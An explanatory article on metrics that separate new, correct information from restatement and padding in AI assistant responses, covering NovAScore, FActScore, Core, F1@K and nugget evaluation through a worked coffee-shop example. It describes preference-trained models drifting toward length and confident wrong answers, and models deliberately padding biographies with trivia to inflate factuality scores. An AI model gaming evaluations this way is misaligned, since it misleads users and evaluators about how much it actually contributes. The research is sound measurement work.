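# Telling new information from fluent elaboration in AI assistants' responses

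## What counts as a contribution, and why it is hard to see

AI assistants, which use large language models to answer people's messages, can write clearly and at length about almost anything. But a response can restate the question in better words, add some remarks that nobody would dispute, and teach the reader almost nothing. Computer scientists have tried to measure how much new information a response contains by breaking it into single statements and counting the new ones. Psychologists have tested whether readers can tell new information from elaboration. This also matters to developers, because they train assistants on people's judgments of which response is better.

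The *informational contribution* of a response is the set of correct, relevant claims in it that the user does not already know. *Elaboration* is text that expands, rewords or decorates existing content without adding such claims. A *claim* is the smallest statement in a response that someone can judge true or false on its own; papers also call it an "atomic fact" or "atomic content unit". A claim that is new but false is an error, and counts as neither contribution nor elaboration.

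This definition of a contribution combines questions that require different evidence. Anyone who has the user's message and the response can check whether the claim is absent from the message. Only the user can say for certain whether they already knew it, and everyone else has to guess. Judging whether the claim is correct and relevant requires evidence about the world and some idea of what the user is trying to do.

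*NOVASCORE* (Ai, Gong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for scoring how much a news article adds to earlier ones. Annotators gave claims separate labels for correctness, redundancy, novelty and *salience*. A salient claim belongs to the main point of the text, so a good summary would keep it. "Novel" meant only that a claim was absent from the earlier articles, and "correct" meant only that it was accurate within the context of the article. The annotators had to memorize the earlier articles, so the researchers knew what these readers had already seen. Nobody knows this about the user of an assistant.

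### Ten claims about a price rise

Suppose the owner of a small online shop writes to an assistant that can search the web: "I sell coffee beans. On March 1 I raised the price of my one-kilogram bag from €20 to €23, and its sales have fallen by a quarter since then. What is going on?" The assistant responds as follows.

> Let's look at what may be happening here. In March you raised the price of your one-kilogram bag by €3, and since that increase its sales have dropped by about 25 percent. Customers weigh price when they decide what to buy, people who shop online can compare sellers in moments, and a small business soon feels a fall in sales. A rival roaster, Harbour Beans, cut the price of its own bag on March 4. The comparison site that lists your shop has moved your bag from its first page to its third. Coffee sales across the country also fell by a fifth in March. It is worth looking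 at the whole picture before you decide what to do next.

Suppose also that the statements about Harbour Beans and the comparison site are true and new to the owner, and that the statement about national coffee sales is false.

| | Claim | Absent from the message? | Unknown to the user? | Correct and relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user raised the price of the bag in March | No | No | Yes |
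| 2 | The rise was €3 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Sales of the bag have fallen by about 25 percent | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | The fall came after the rise | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Customers weigh price when they buy | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Online shoppers can compare sellers quickly | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | A small business soon feels a fall in sales | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 | Harbour Beans cut its price on March 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
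| 9 | The comparison site moved the bag from page one to page three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | National coffee sales fell by a fifth in March | Yes | Yes | No |

Claims 1 to 4 are *restatements*, meaning claims that the user's message already makes or implies. Of the other six, three are general truths that any shopkeeper knows and one is false. The contribution is the remaining two claims out of ten, or 33 of the response's 120 words.

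It is easy to overestimate the contribution because every sentence is grammatical and on topic, and nine of the ten claims are true. A claim's prominence doesn't show that it is new, either. Claim 3 belongs in any summary of the response, but the user supplied it. Claim 10 is false, but it is as specific as claims 8 and 9 and has the same confident tone, so the wording gives the owner no reason to trust it less. An owner who believes it may conclude that the whole market is down and stop looking at the rival.

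### How a text becomes a list of claims

Ten claims are easy to sort by hand, but for thousands of responses, researchers use a language model to split the text into claims according to a set of rules. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes one such method, Claimify. Software cuts the response into sentences. A language model then discards sentences with nothing checkable in them and trims the uncheckable parts from the rest. It looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" that could refer to several people, and drops the sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on the meaning. It then rewrites what is left as separate statements that make sense alone. In the coffee example, "its sales have dropped" has to become a statement that sales of one shop's one-kilogram bag have dropped since March.

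Errors in that last step can be hard to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes health care regulation might mark it false, even though the original sentence was accurate.

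The rules also exclude some sentences from the count. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) excludes introductions, summaries, general opinions and suggestions, so the first and last sentences of the coffee response would not be counted, which loses little. But "ask your ten best customers why they left" would also be excluded, because advice is neither true nor false, even though it might be the most useful line the owner could get.

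A response's contribution score depends on how finely its claims are split. *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text, defines an atomic claim as a single assertion that cannot be broken down further. Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that splitting has a clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into a claim about each state, but the California claim yields "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". If a finer splitter turns claim 8 into "Harbour Beans cut its price" and "the cut came on March 4", the contribution of the same response rises from two claims in ten to three in eleven, or from 20 to 27 percent. Such percentages are therefore comparable only when the same splitter produced them.

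People do not find the task obvious either. Three annotators marked which sentences in a set of Microsoft Copilot answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement in the first practice round was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements.

### Entailment

To test whether the user's message already contains a claim, researchers usually ask whether the message *entails* it. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is very probably true. This is looser than the definition in linguistics, where the second must be true in every situation in which the first is. Poliak (2020), *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives examples from the datasets. "Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries" entails that the team interviewed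 more than 60,000 adults. "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" does not entail that Becker is a Wimbledon champion. Becker did win Wimbledon, but the test concerns only what follows from the text. Many datasets sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second.

Splitting a text into claims and checking each one by entailment is now standard. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training summarizers, uses one language model to list the claims in a passage and another to check whether the source entails each one.

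If the owner's message is the first text, the test marks claims 1 to 4 of the coffee response as implied by it, including the €3 that the owner never wrote but plainly implied. Claims 8, 9 and 10 come out neutral, and the test cannot separate the true ones from the false one. Claims 5 to 7 are general truths, and they are harder to place because the verdict depends on the judge. The message does not mention how customers behave, so a strict judge calls these claims neutral and they pass as new. But a reader of the message would think it probable that customers weigh price, having thought so beforehand, and Poliak notes that the datasets often call for world knowledge, so another judge could call the claims implied.

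An entailment check can also fail in the other direction. The owner's figures imply that revenue from the bag is down by about 14 percent, since the price rose by 15 percent and unit sales fell by a quarter. The check would class that as a restatement, even though an owner who had not done the calculation would learn something from it.

### Preference training, reward models and LLM judges

*Preference training* means training a model to produce responses that people, or models standing in for them, choose over others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt and use those choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, the assistant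 generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(*x*, *A*) is the score of response *A* to prompt *x*, the probability that a judge prefers *A* to *B* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. This is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

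The formula has no term for truth or novelty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the labeler happened to be using. Suppose a labeler compares the coffee response with a two-sentence one that has only claims 8 and 9, and picks the longer one. The labeler may have found the restatements attentive, or may have thought claim 10 was a valuable extra fact, but the dataset records the same preference either way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are judgments, not ground truth, and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

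Lambert prints answers from two versions of one model, with and without preference training, to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. By Lambert's account the information is similar, but the preference-trained version adds headings, numbered lists and length, even though its training used a variant meant to control length. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. One pair is weak evidence about training in general, but it is a fair example of the problem.

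Increasingly, the chooser is an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to say which of two responses is better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes the use of such judges both to rank assistants and to supply feedback in training. A well-known judging prompt that Lambert reproduces lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and tells the judge not to let length influence its verdict. More detail usually makes a response longer, so these two instructions tend to conflict. The prompt does not mention what the user already knew. Verdicts can also vary from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each comparison to the same judge 50 times, and argues that a forced choice can overstate the evidence that one response is better.

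### Fluency

The *fluency* of a text is how easily people read and understand it, whatever it says. Psychologists use the word for what the reader feels. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease or effort in mental work, and separates the ease of recognizing something, such as a word in clear print, from the ease of understanding its meaning. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) add, in the review *Metacognitive experiences as information*, that different sources of ease feel much alike. Even furrowing one's brow makes a task seem harder. The coffee response is easy for the owner to read partly because the prose is clear and partly because the owner already knew seven of the ten claims, but the owner can't tell these sources apart by the feeling of ease. Experiments can test whether readers mistake that ease for insight.

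### When elaboration is worth having

Elaboration can still be useful. Lambert argues that the style of a text is crucial to how people learn the information in it. This seems right, though Lambert's book supports it with argument rather than measurement. Restatement can also expose a misreading. If the response had put the price rise in April, the owner would have spotted the mistake at once.

Padding can be hard to distinguish from content even when researchers write the padding on purpose. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give sample answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. In one pair, a sentence naming three benefits becomes a numbered list of the same three, so only the format changes. In their example of verbosity, the long version is much harder to read than the short one, but it also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of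 30 minutes a day, and some readers will not have known about that minimum.

A definition can help someone who already has every fact. The coffee seller knows that the price rose by 15 percent and sales fell by 25 percent. If a response adds that economists call the ratio of those two numbers the price elasticity of demand, the owner can work it out as about 1.7 and compare it with what happened after earlier price rises. An example from another shop might also help, as might presenting the facts in a different order. An owner who heard about the Harbour Beans cut weeks ago and thought nothing of it may see it differently once the two dates, March 1 and March 4, are side by side.

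## Counting what is new: the NovAScore metric

Ai and colleagues trace research on measuring new information to the Topic Detection and Tracking campaigns, in which researchers clustered news stories by similarity to spot reports of new events. From 2002 to 2004, the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared data, ran novelty tracks on the finer task of finding individual sentences that add something new.

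NovAScore, a metric that Ai and colleagues published in 2024, assesses the novelty of each claim separately and then combines the results into one number for the document. Whole sentences are harder to classify because one sentence can contain both old and new claims. The second sentence of the coffee response, for example, contains four claims, all of which the owner had already made. If it had also mentioned Harbour Beans, which would have been new, it would have been wrong to label the whole sentence either "new" or "old".

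### How the score works

In a single call, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, lists the claims in the target article, writes a summary of the article, and marks the claims that the summary mentions as salient. The claims are a little broader than the smallest possible statements because Ai and colleagues wanted each to express one complete message.

The system next searches a database of claims from earlier articles for ones to compare with each new claim. Each stored claim has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each new claim, the system retrieves up to five earlier claims with a similarity of at least 0.6.

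Ai and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a claim is new. The similarity test, which takes the least computation, counts a claim as old if its similarity to any earlier claim is 0.6 or more. The entailment test joins the retrieved earlier claims into one text and counts the claim as old if GPT-4o judges that the text entails it. The question-answering test has GPT-4o write three questions that the claim answers, then try to answer them from the earlier claims. The claim counts as old if the combined answer has a similarity to it of 0.85 or more.

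The entailment test counts a claim as new if it contradicts the earlier text or is neutral toward it. This makes sense for news, where a corrected death toll is new information. But in a response to a user, it can raise the score for a misreading. If the coffee response had put the price rise in April, the test would have counted that mistake as new information.

The last step combines the verdicts. For a document with *n* claims,

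$$\text{NovAScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\,\bigl(w_s S_i + w_{ns}(1-S_i)\bigr)$$

where *N* is 1 for a new claim and 0 for an old one, and *S* is 1 for a salient claim and 0 for any other. A new salient claim earns the weight *w*<sub>s</sub>, which is always 1. A new claim that is not salient earns a smaller weight that depends on *p*, the share of the document's claims that are salient. With the settings that worked best on one of the two public datasets, this weight is

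$$w_{ns} = \min\bigl(1,\ (p-0.5)^3+0.7\bigr)$$

The weight is 0.7 when half the claims are salient, about 0.64 when one in ten is, and about 0.76 when nine in ten are. This is meant to keep an article made up mostly of minor claims from scoring well just because those claims are new.

The formula divides by the number of claims rather than their total weight, so even an article whose claims are all new scores below 1 unless every claim is salient. The highest score such an article can get is 0.85 if half the claims are salient and 0.67 if a tenth are. A NovAScore of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the claims are new.

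### How well it matches people's judgments

Ai and colleagues first compared the score with labels that people had given to whole articles. They took 500 news documents from the TAP-DLND 1.0 dataset, each judged against three source documents and half labeled novel. The score correlated with the labels at 0.626 using the entailment test, 0.545 using similarity alone, and 0.508 using question answering. These figures exclude salience weighting because it did not help on this dataset.

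Results were weaker on APWSJ, a collection of Associated Press and Wall Street Journal articles in date order. The correlation was 0.476 with salience weighting and 0.442 without it. Ai and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the best values on these datasets, so some of that small gain may come from the tuning. A perfect correlation was impossible because the labels in this comparison were yes or no while the score is graded, so two articles that are 40 and 90 percent new can both deserve the label "novel".

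Labels for whole articles can't be used to check the verdicts on single claims, so the researchers made their own set of 32 news articles on eight topics. Two annotators labeled every claim and then settled their disagreements. Measured against the final labels, the entailment test had an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for question answering and 0.83 for similarity.

That 0.94 probably overstates performance a little. In the first article on each topic, every correct claim that does not repeat another is new by definition, so new claims probably far outnumbered old ones. The macro F1 score, which gives old and new claims equal weight, was 0.84. The annotators had some trouble with old claims too. Ai and colleagues had secretly added paraphrases of earlier articles as a check, and of 22 claims that should have counted as old, the annotators marked about four as new.

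The highest correlation in the paper, 0.920, comes from the same 32 articles and compares the automatic score with one computed from the annotators' labels. It falls to 0.835 when the scores account for salience, because GPT-4o and the annotators often disagreed about which claims were salient. The set is small, and outsiders can't repeat this part of the validation because the articles are proprietary. The researchers also didn't measure how many claims GPT-4o left out when it listed them.

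### Scoring the coffee response

Ai and colleagues built NovAScore to compare news documents with earlier ones. Applying it to an assistant's response, with the user's message as the only earlier text, is an illustration. Their validation does not cover this use.

Suppose the summary of the coffee response reads: "Sales of the bag have fallen by about 25 percent since the price rise in March. A rival has cut its price, and the comparison site has moved the bag to its third page." Five of the ten claims (1, 3, 4, 8 and 9) are then salient, and a new claim outside the summary scores 0.7. Suppose also that the entailment judge is strict and labels the general truths in claims 5 to 7 neutral.

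| | Claim | New relative to the message? | Salient? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price raised in March | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Rise of €3 | No | No | 0 |
| 3 | Sales down about 25 percent | No | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Fall came after the rise | No | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Customers weigh price | Yes | No | 0.7 |
| 6 | Online shoppers compare quickly | Yes | No | 0.7 |
| 7 | Small businesses soon feel a fall | Yes | No | 0.7 |
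| 8 | Harbour Beans cut its price | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 9 | Comparison site moved the bag | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 10 | National sales fell by a fifth (false) | Yes | No | 0.7 |

Six of the ten claims count as new, and two of those six are salient. The points add up to 4.8, and dividing by the ten claims gives a NovAScore of 0.48. The true contribution is two claims in ten, or 0.2.

The three general truths account for 0.21 of the 0.28 excess, and the false claim accounts for 0.07. NovAScore doesn't check whether a claim is true or estimate what the user knows. The lack of an estimate matters less for news, because earlier articles are a reasonable stand-in for what someone following the story has read. But a three-sentence message reveals little of what a shop owner knows about selling coffee.

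The lack of a truth check is the easier problem to fix. The annotators in the claim-level study judged novelty only for claims they had already marked as correct, and an automatic version could do the same by adding a separate fact-checking step. That would remove claim 10, leaving 4.1 points over nine claims, and lower the score only slightly, to 0.46. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem in measuring how far the output of small language models departs from their training text. Nonsense easily counts as novel by that measure, so for tasks with checkable answers the paper counts only correct ones.

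Their study also shows that a novelty score depends heavily on the earlier text chosen for comparison. Price elasticity is surely covered in any large training corpus, so an explanation of it would score as old against that corpus, even though it may be new to the coffee seller.

Small choices change the score considerably. If a lenient entailment judge treats the three general truths as implied by the message, the score drops to 0.27. With a strict judge and no salience weighting, it is 0.60. If the summary includes the false figure about national sales, the score rises from 0.48 to 0.51 because the false claim then gets full weight.

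### Testing novelty scores without human labels

Agreement with human labels is useful evidence only if the labels measure novelty. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) found reason to doubt that they do for scientific papers. They compared eight automatic scores with reviewers' novelty ratings of papers at a machine learning conference, using only papers that the reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. Only RAG-Novelty tracked the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of technical novelty. It uses a language model that reads a paper's title and abstract along with statistics about similar papers.

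But that correlation barely changed when Liu and Zhai swapped in another paper's statistics, and it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. The language model seems to have been rating how good the paper was. That was enough to produce the correlation because the reviewers' novelty ratings closely matched their accept-or-reject decisions.

Their benchmark uses no labels. It scores a paper against a pool of other papers, changes the pool in a controlled way, and checks whether the score moves in the right direction. For example, adding a copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the pool should lower its novelty score. The researchers ran all of these tests on eight systems, using about 1,000 AI research papers for most of them.

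Four of the eight systems rely on embeddings. The table below omits two of these, which did no better than guessing even when the pool contained an exact copy of the paper. Of the other two, one measures a paper's distance from its nearest neighbor in the pool, and the other (relative neighborhood density) measures how crowded the paper's surroundings are. The AI Scientist judge is a language model that searches the pool and decides whether an idea is new. The researchers tested it on fewer papers to save money. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each score fell as it should. Guessing would give at most 50 percent, and a score that did not change counts as a failure.

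| System | Copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of its claims added | Later papers in place of recent earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 100 | 99 | 66 | 42 |
| Neighborhood density | 99 | 97 | 53 | 36 |
| AI Scientist judge | 70 | 73 | 50 | 40 |
| NovAScore | 73 | 49 | 43 | 31 |
| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 26 | 24 | 17 |

Nearest neighbor and neighborhood density catch copies and paraphrases of a paper almost every time. They do much worse when the paper's claims are scattered among several others, since no single paper in the pool then looks much like it. Splitting a text into claims ought to handle this case, but NovAScore handled it poorly. When Liu and Zhai planted paraphrases of all of a paper's claims in the pool, the average NovAScore fell only from 0.64 to 0.59, when it should have fallen close to zero.

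Part of the trouble may be the model, since Liu and Zhai ran NovAScore on GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, with minimal reasoning, whereas Ai and colleagues had used GPT-4o. Scientific abstracts also differ greatly from news. OpenNovelty, a more expensive system in which language models compare a paper's contributions with candidate earlier papers one by one, traced 76 to 78 percent of cases with scattered claims to the planted text and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. So comparing texts claim by claim can work, but 0.94 accuracy on one set of news articles does not guarantee that it will work elsewhere or with a cheaper model.

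The last column of the table shows results for a test of *subsumption*, the absorption of a paper's contribution into later work. A paper from 2020 should look less novel when compared with papers from the following months than with papers from just before it, because some of the later papers have taken up its ideas. No system passed reliably, and the best scored 54 percent. Liu and Zhai checked that the test was fair by looking only at papers cited by at least one paper in the later group, and most systems still did no better than chance.

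A user can absorb an idea in much the same way. The coffee seller might have learned years ago that people buy less of something when it costs more, without ever putting it in those words, and so have no use for claim 5. Current scores might not detect this even with a complete record of everything the seller had read or written.

### Scores for conversations

Several metrics from 2025 and 2026 score answers or dialogue, and some come close to what the coffee example needs. But none of those described here splits an assistant's response into claims and removes the ones already in the user's message.

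*Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) compares an answer directly with its question. One of its measures joins the two and computes the share of word pairs that are neither repeated nor present in the question. A measure like this misses restatements that use different words. "Dropped by about 25 percent" shares no word pair with "fallen by a quarter", so the restatement would count as new.

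*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) uses a language model to count the small factual units in an assistant's replies. The model's counts correlated with human counts at 0.70, close to the 0.73 between two human coders. But this kind of count measures all the information in a reply, including what the user already had.

Much of what a model writes can be copied from its input. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examined text that language models had produced from the records of 167,034 patients. For one of the ten tasks, the output included 1.03 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from the context. The entire corpus contained 272.6 million tokens of unique text usable for training.

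The metric most similar to NovAScore is the "extension rate" in *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study in which groups of five AI agents discussed short news items. The extension rate is the share of an agent's claims that go beyond the original news item. A language model rates how well each statement in the item supports a claim, and the claim counts as an extension if the highest rating is below 0.75. With the owner's message in place of the news item and a strict judge, the coffee response would have an extension rate of 0.6.

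This method looks at one source statement at a time, so it could count as new a claim that follows only from several statements together, such as the 14 percent fall in revenue. NovAScore joins the retrieved claims first, so it would be more likely to classify that claim as old. Jiang and colleagues compared another of their measures with human judgments, but not this method.

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, score an assistant's answers directly and take the user's question into account. They split each answer into sentences and compute an embedding *z* for each. The gain from one sentence is

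$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(1+\alpha\, z^{\top}J^{-1}z\bigr)$$

where *α* is larger the more similar the sentence is to the question, and the matrix *J* keeps track of what earlier sentences have covered. Suppose that *α* is 1, *z* has length 1, and *J* starts as the identity matrix. A sentence then earns 0.35 the first time, 0.20 if the assistant repeats it, and 0.14 the third time. A sentence on an unrelated but equally relevant point would still earn the full 0.35. In tests, adding repetitive padding to responses raised the total by only 0.11, while adding new, relevant material raised it by 5.7.

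The formula can reward an answer for restating the question. He and colleagues define progress as what the answers add once the question is known, but in the calculation the question affects only *α*, while *J* builds up from the assistant's sentences alone. A sentence that repeats the owner's message is very similar to it, so it gets a high *α*, and it isn't penalized for repetition the first time. By this formula, the restatement in the coffee response would probably score at least as high as the sentence about Harbour Beans.

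He and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't capture a user's private knowledge and doesn't test factual accuracy. On one benchmark, it predicted which of two conversations people preferred in 84 percent of cases, compared with 72 to 82 percent for LLM judges. On another, it predicted 66 percent. That is impressive for a method that uses so little compute, but people may prefer a response for many reasons, so the results are only indirect evidence that the score measures new information.

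In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) asked people about information more directly. Annotators read excerpts from televised debates and community meetings and rated how far each contribution advanced the group's understanding. Software kept a running list of claims, adding to it or revising it as people spoke. The number of changes a contribution made to the list correlated with the ratings at about 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the number of claims and 0.70 for length alone, so keeping track of what had already come up added very little.

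The software also compares each claim only with earlier claims by the same speaker, to avoid merging the views of people who disagree. In a chat with an assistant, it would therefore count the assistant's restatement of a user's claim as new.

In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues looked for the rule that best predicted people's ratings of a whole contribution from the scores of its single claims. The best rule averaged the two highest scores on each quality, such as novelty and relevance, and then took the lowest of those averages. It matched people's ratings more closely than averaging over all the claims, as NovAScore does. If readers judge an assistant's responses in the same way, the coffee response would get full credit for claims 8 and 9, and the other eight claims would not lower its rating.

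## Counting what is correct: FActScore and its successors

NovAScore gives credit for false claims as long as they are new. Metrics built to catch language models' errors have the opposite gap, since they check whether each claim is true but mostly take no account of whether the reader needed it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed the best known of them. It is the share of a response's claims that a trusted source supports. If *A* is the list of claims and *C* is the source,

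$$f = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts that it answers.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and freelancers checked each claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5 percent. Those systems are long out of date, but the method spread. Checking by hand cost $4 a biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

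The metric assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. Biographies roughly meet the first two conditions, but the third is a problem for anyone interested in what the reader learns. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same three assumptions.

Suppose the source for the coffee response is the web plus the owner's message. That source supports nine of the ten claims, so the response scores 0.9, although only two claims help the owner. Cutting the statements about Harbour Beans, the comparison site and national sales would raise the score to 1, but the owner would learn nothing from the seven true claims that remained.

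The choice of source can make this worse. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) extended claim-by-claim checking to nine tasks, most with their own source or test. For summaries, the source is the text that the user supplied, and a claim that doesn't follow from it counts as an error even if it is true. That rule is sensible for summaries, but a strict judge applying it to the coffee response would pass only the four claims that repeat what the owner wrote. It would fail the rest, including the two useful ones, and the score would be 0.4.

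### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained two small models to write badly on purpose. One version of each wrote things that are true of almost anyone, and another repeated easy facts in different words. The table gives the percentage of supported claims in the models' biographies before and after applying a filter, also called Core.

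| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, easily outscored a normal Mistral biography by writing trivia. It did worse at repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did when Core was used.

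Core starts from a list of claims that are almost certain for any subject of the relevant kind. For biographies, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A language model estimates the probability *p* of each new claim given each item on the list, and the claim's weight is −log *p* for the item that makes the claim most likely. A claim with a probability of 0.98 weighs 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.01 weighs 4.6. Core drops claims that follow from the list. It then picks the set of remaining claims that has the greatest total weight and in which no claim entails another, so ten paraphrases become one claim. Only this set goes on to fact-checking.

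Users can also write their own list of knowledge to cancel. If the coffee seller's list held everything in the message plus the three general truths about shopping, claims 1 to 7 would be removed. Two of the remaining three claims are true, so the score would be 0.67. Jiang and colleagues did not test this use, and someone would still have to write down what the owner knows. They also judged Core by whether it lowered the scores of deliberately bad text, not by whether it agreed with human ratings.

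### Adding recall: F1@K

Even with filtering, scoring a model by its share of correct claims can reward it for writing less. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore also leaves out prompts that a model declines to answer, so a model can raise its average by declining hard ones. To prevent this, Ravichander and colleagues score a refusal as zero when the task calls for an answer.

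Wei and colleagues suggested a broader remedy in 2024, along with LongFact, a set of fact-seeking prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a system that checks claims with Google searches. Their F1@K combines precision, the share of claims that are correct, with an estimate of recall, the share of the expected facts that the response supplies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same formula. If *S* is the number of supported claims in a response, *n* is the total number of claims, and *K* is the number of correct claims that counts as complete, then

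$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the score is 0 if *S* is 0.

Suppose *K* is 20. The coffee response has nine supported claims out of ten, so its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.45, and its F1@K is 0.60. A response with only the two useful claims has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, and scores 0.18. Adding eleven more true remarks like "customers weigh price" to the original response would raise its score to 0.98.

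Recall here counts any correct claim. Song and colleagues set the target, *K*, to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested on that kind of prompt, so a plain answer looks incomplete if most models pad theirs. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the score, with GPT-5 as the checker, and takes *K* from the median number of supported claims.

Better claim extraction removes some of the credit that responses get for trivial or repeated claims. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and it split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." VeriScore (Song et al.) is meant to extract only events and states that evidence can confirm or refute, and raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons. But VeriScore may still extract a restatement of the user's message, because the restatement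 can describe a checkable event.

### Nuggets: listing what a good answer must contain

A more direct way to measure recall is to decide in advance what the answer should contain. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, have done this since the question-answering track of 2003. An assessor lists the relevant facts, called *nuggets*, and marks as vital those that a good answer must contain. The assessor then notes which nuggets appear in each system's answer, however they are worded. According to *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), nugget-based methods are now the standard way to measure the relevance of long responses.

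For the coffee seller, an assessor might list three vital nuggets: the Harbour Beans price cut, the move to page three, and a fault that has made the shop's checkout reject some cards since March 2. The response contains two of the three and scores 0.67. A two-sentence response with only claims 8 and 9 would get the same score. Restatements and general truths don't raise the score unless the assessor lists them. They don't lower it either, and neither does the false claim about national sales.

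Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Great Nugget Recall* that writing the lists takes about two and a half hours per question. They automated the work for the 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. In their AutoNuggetizer, GPT-4o reads the relevant documents in turn and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets. It labels each one "vital" or "okay", and the software keeps the top 20. GPT-4o then marks whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

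One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. A sample answer stated three times, in slightly different words, that they captured people and supplied them to European traders. This matched one vital nugget, and the repetitions added nothing. The answer fully covered two of the four vital nuggets that Pradeep and colleagues print for the question. It missed the wars that rulers waged to take more captives, and only partly covered the exchange of captives for firearms.

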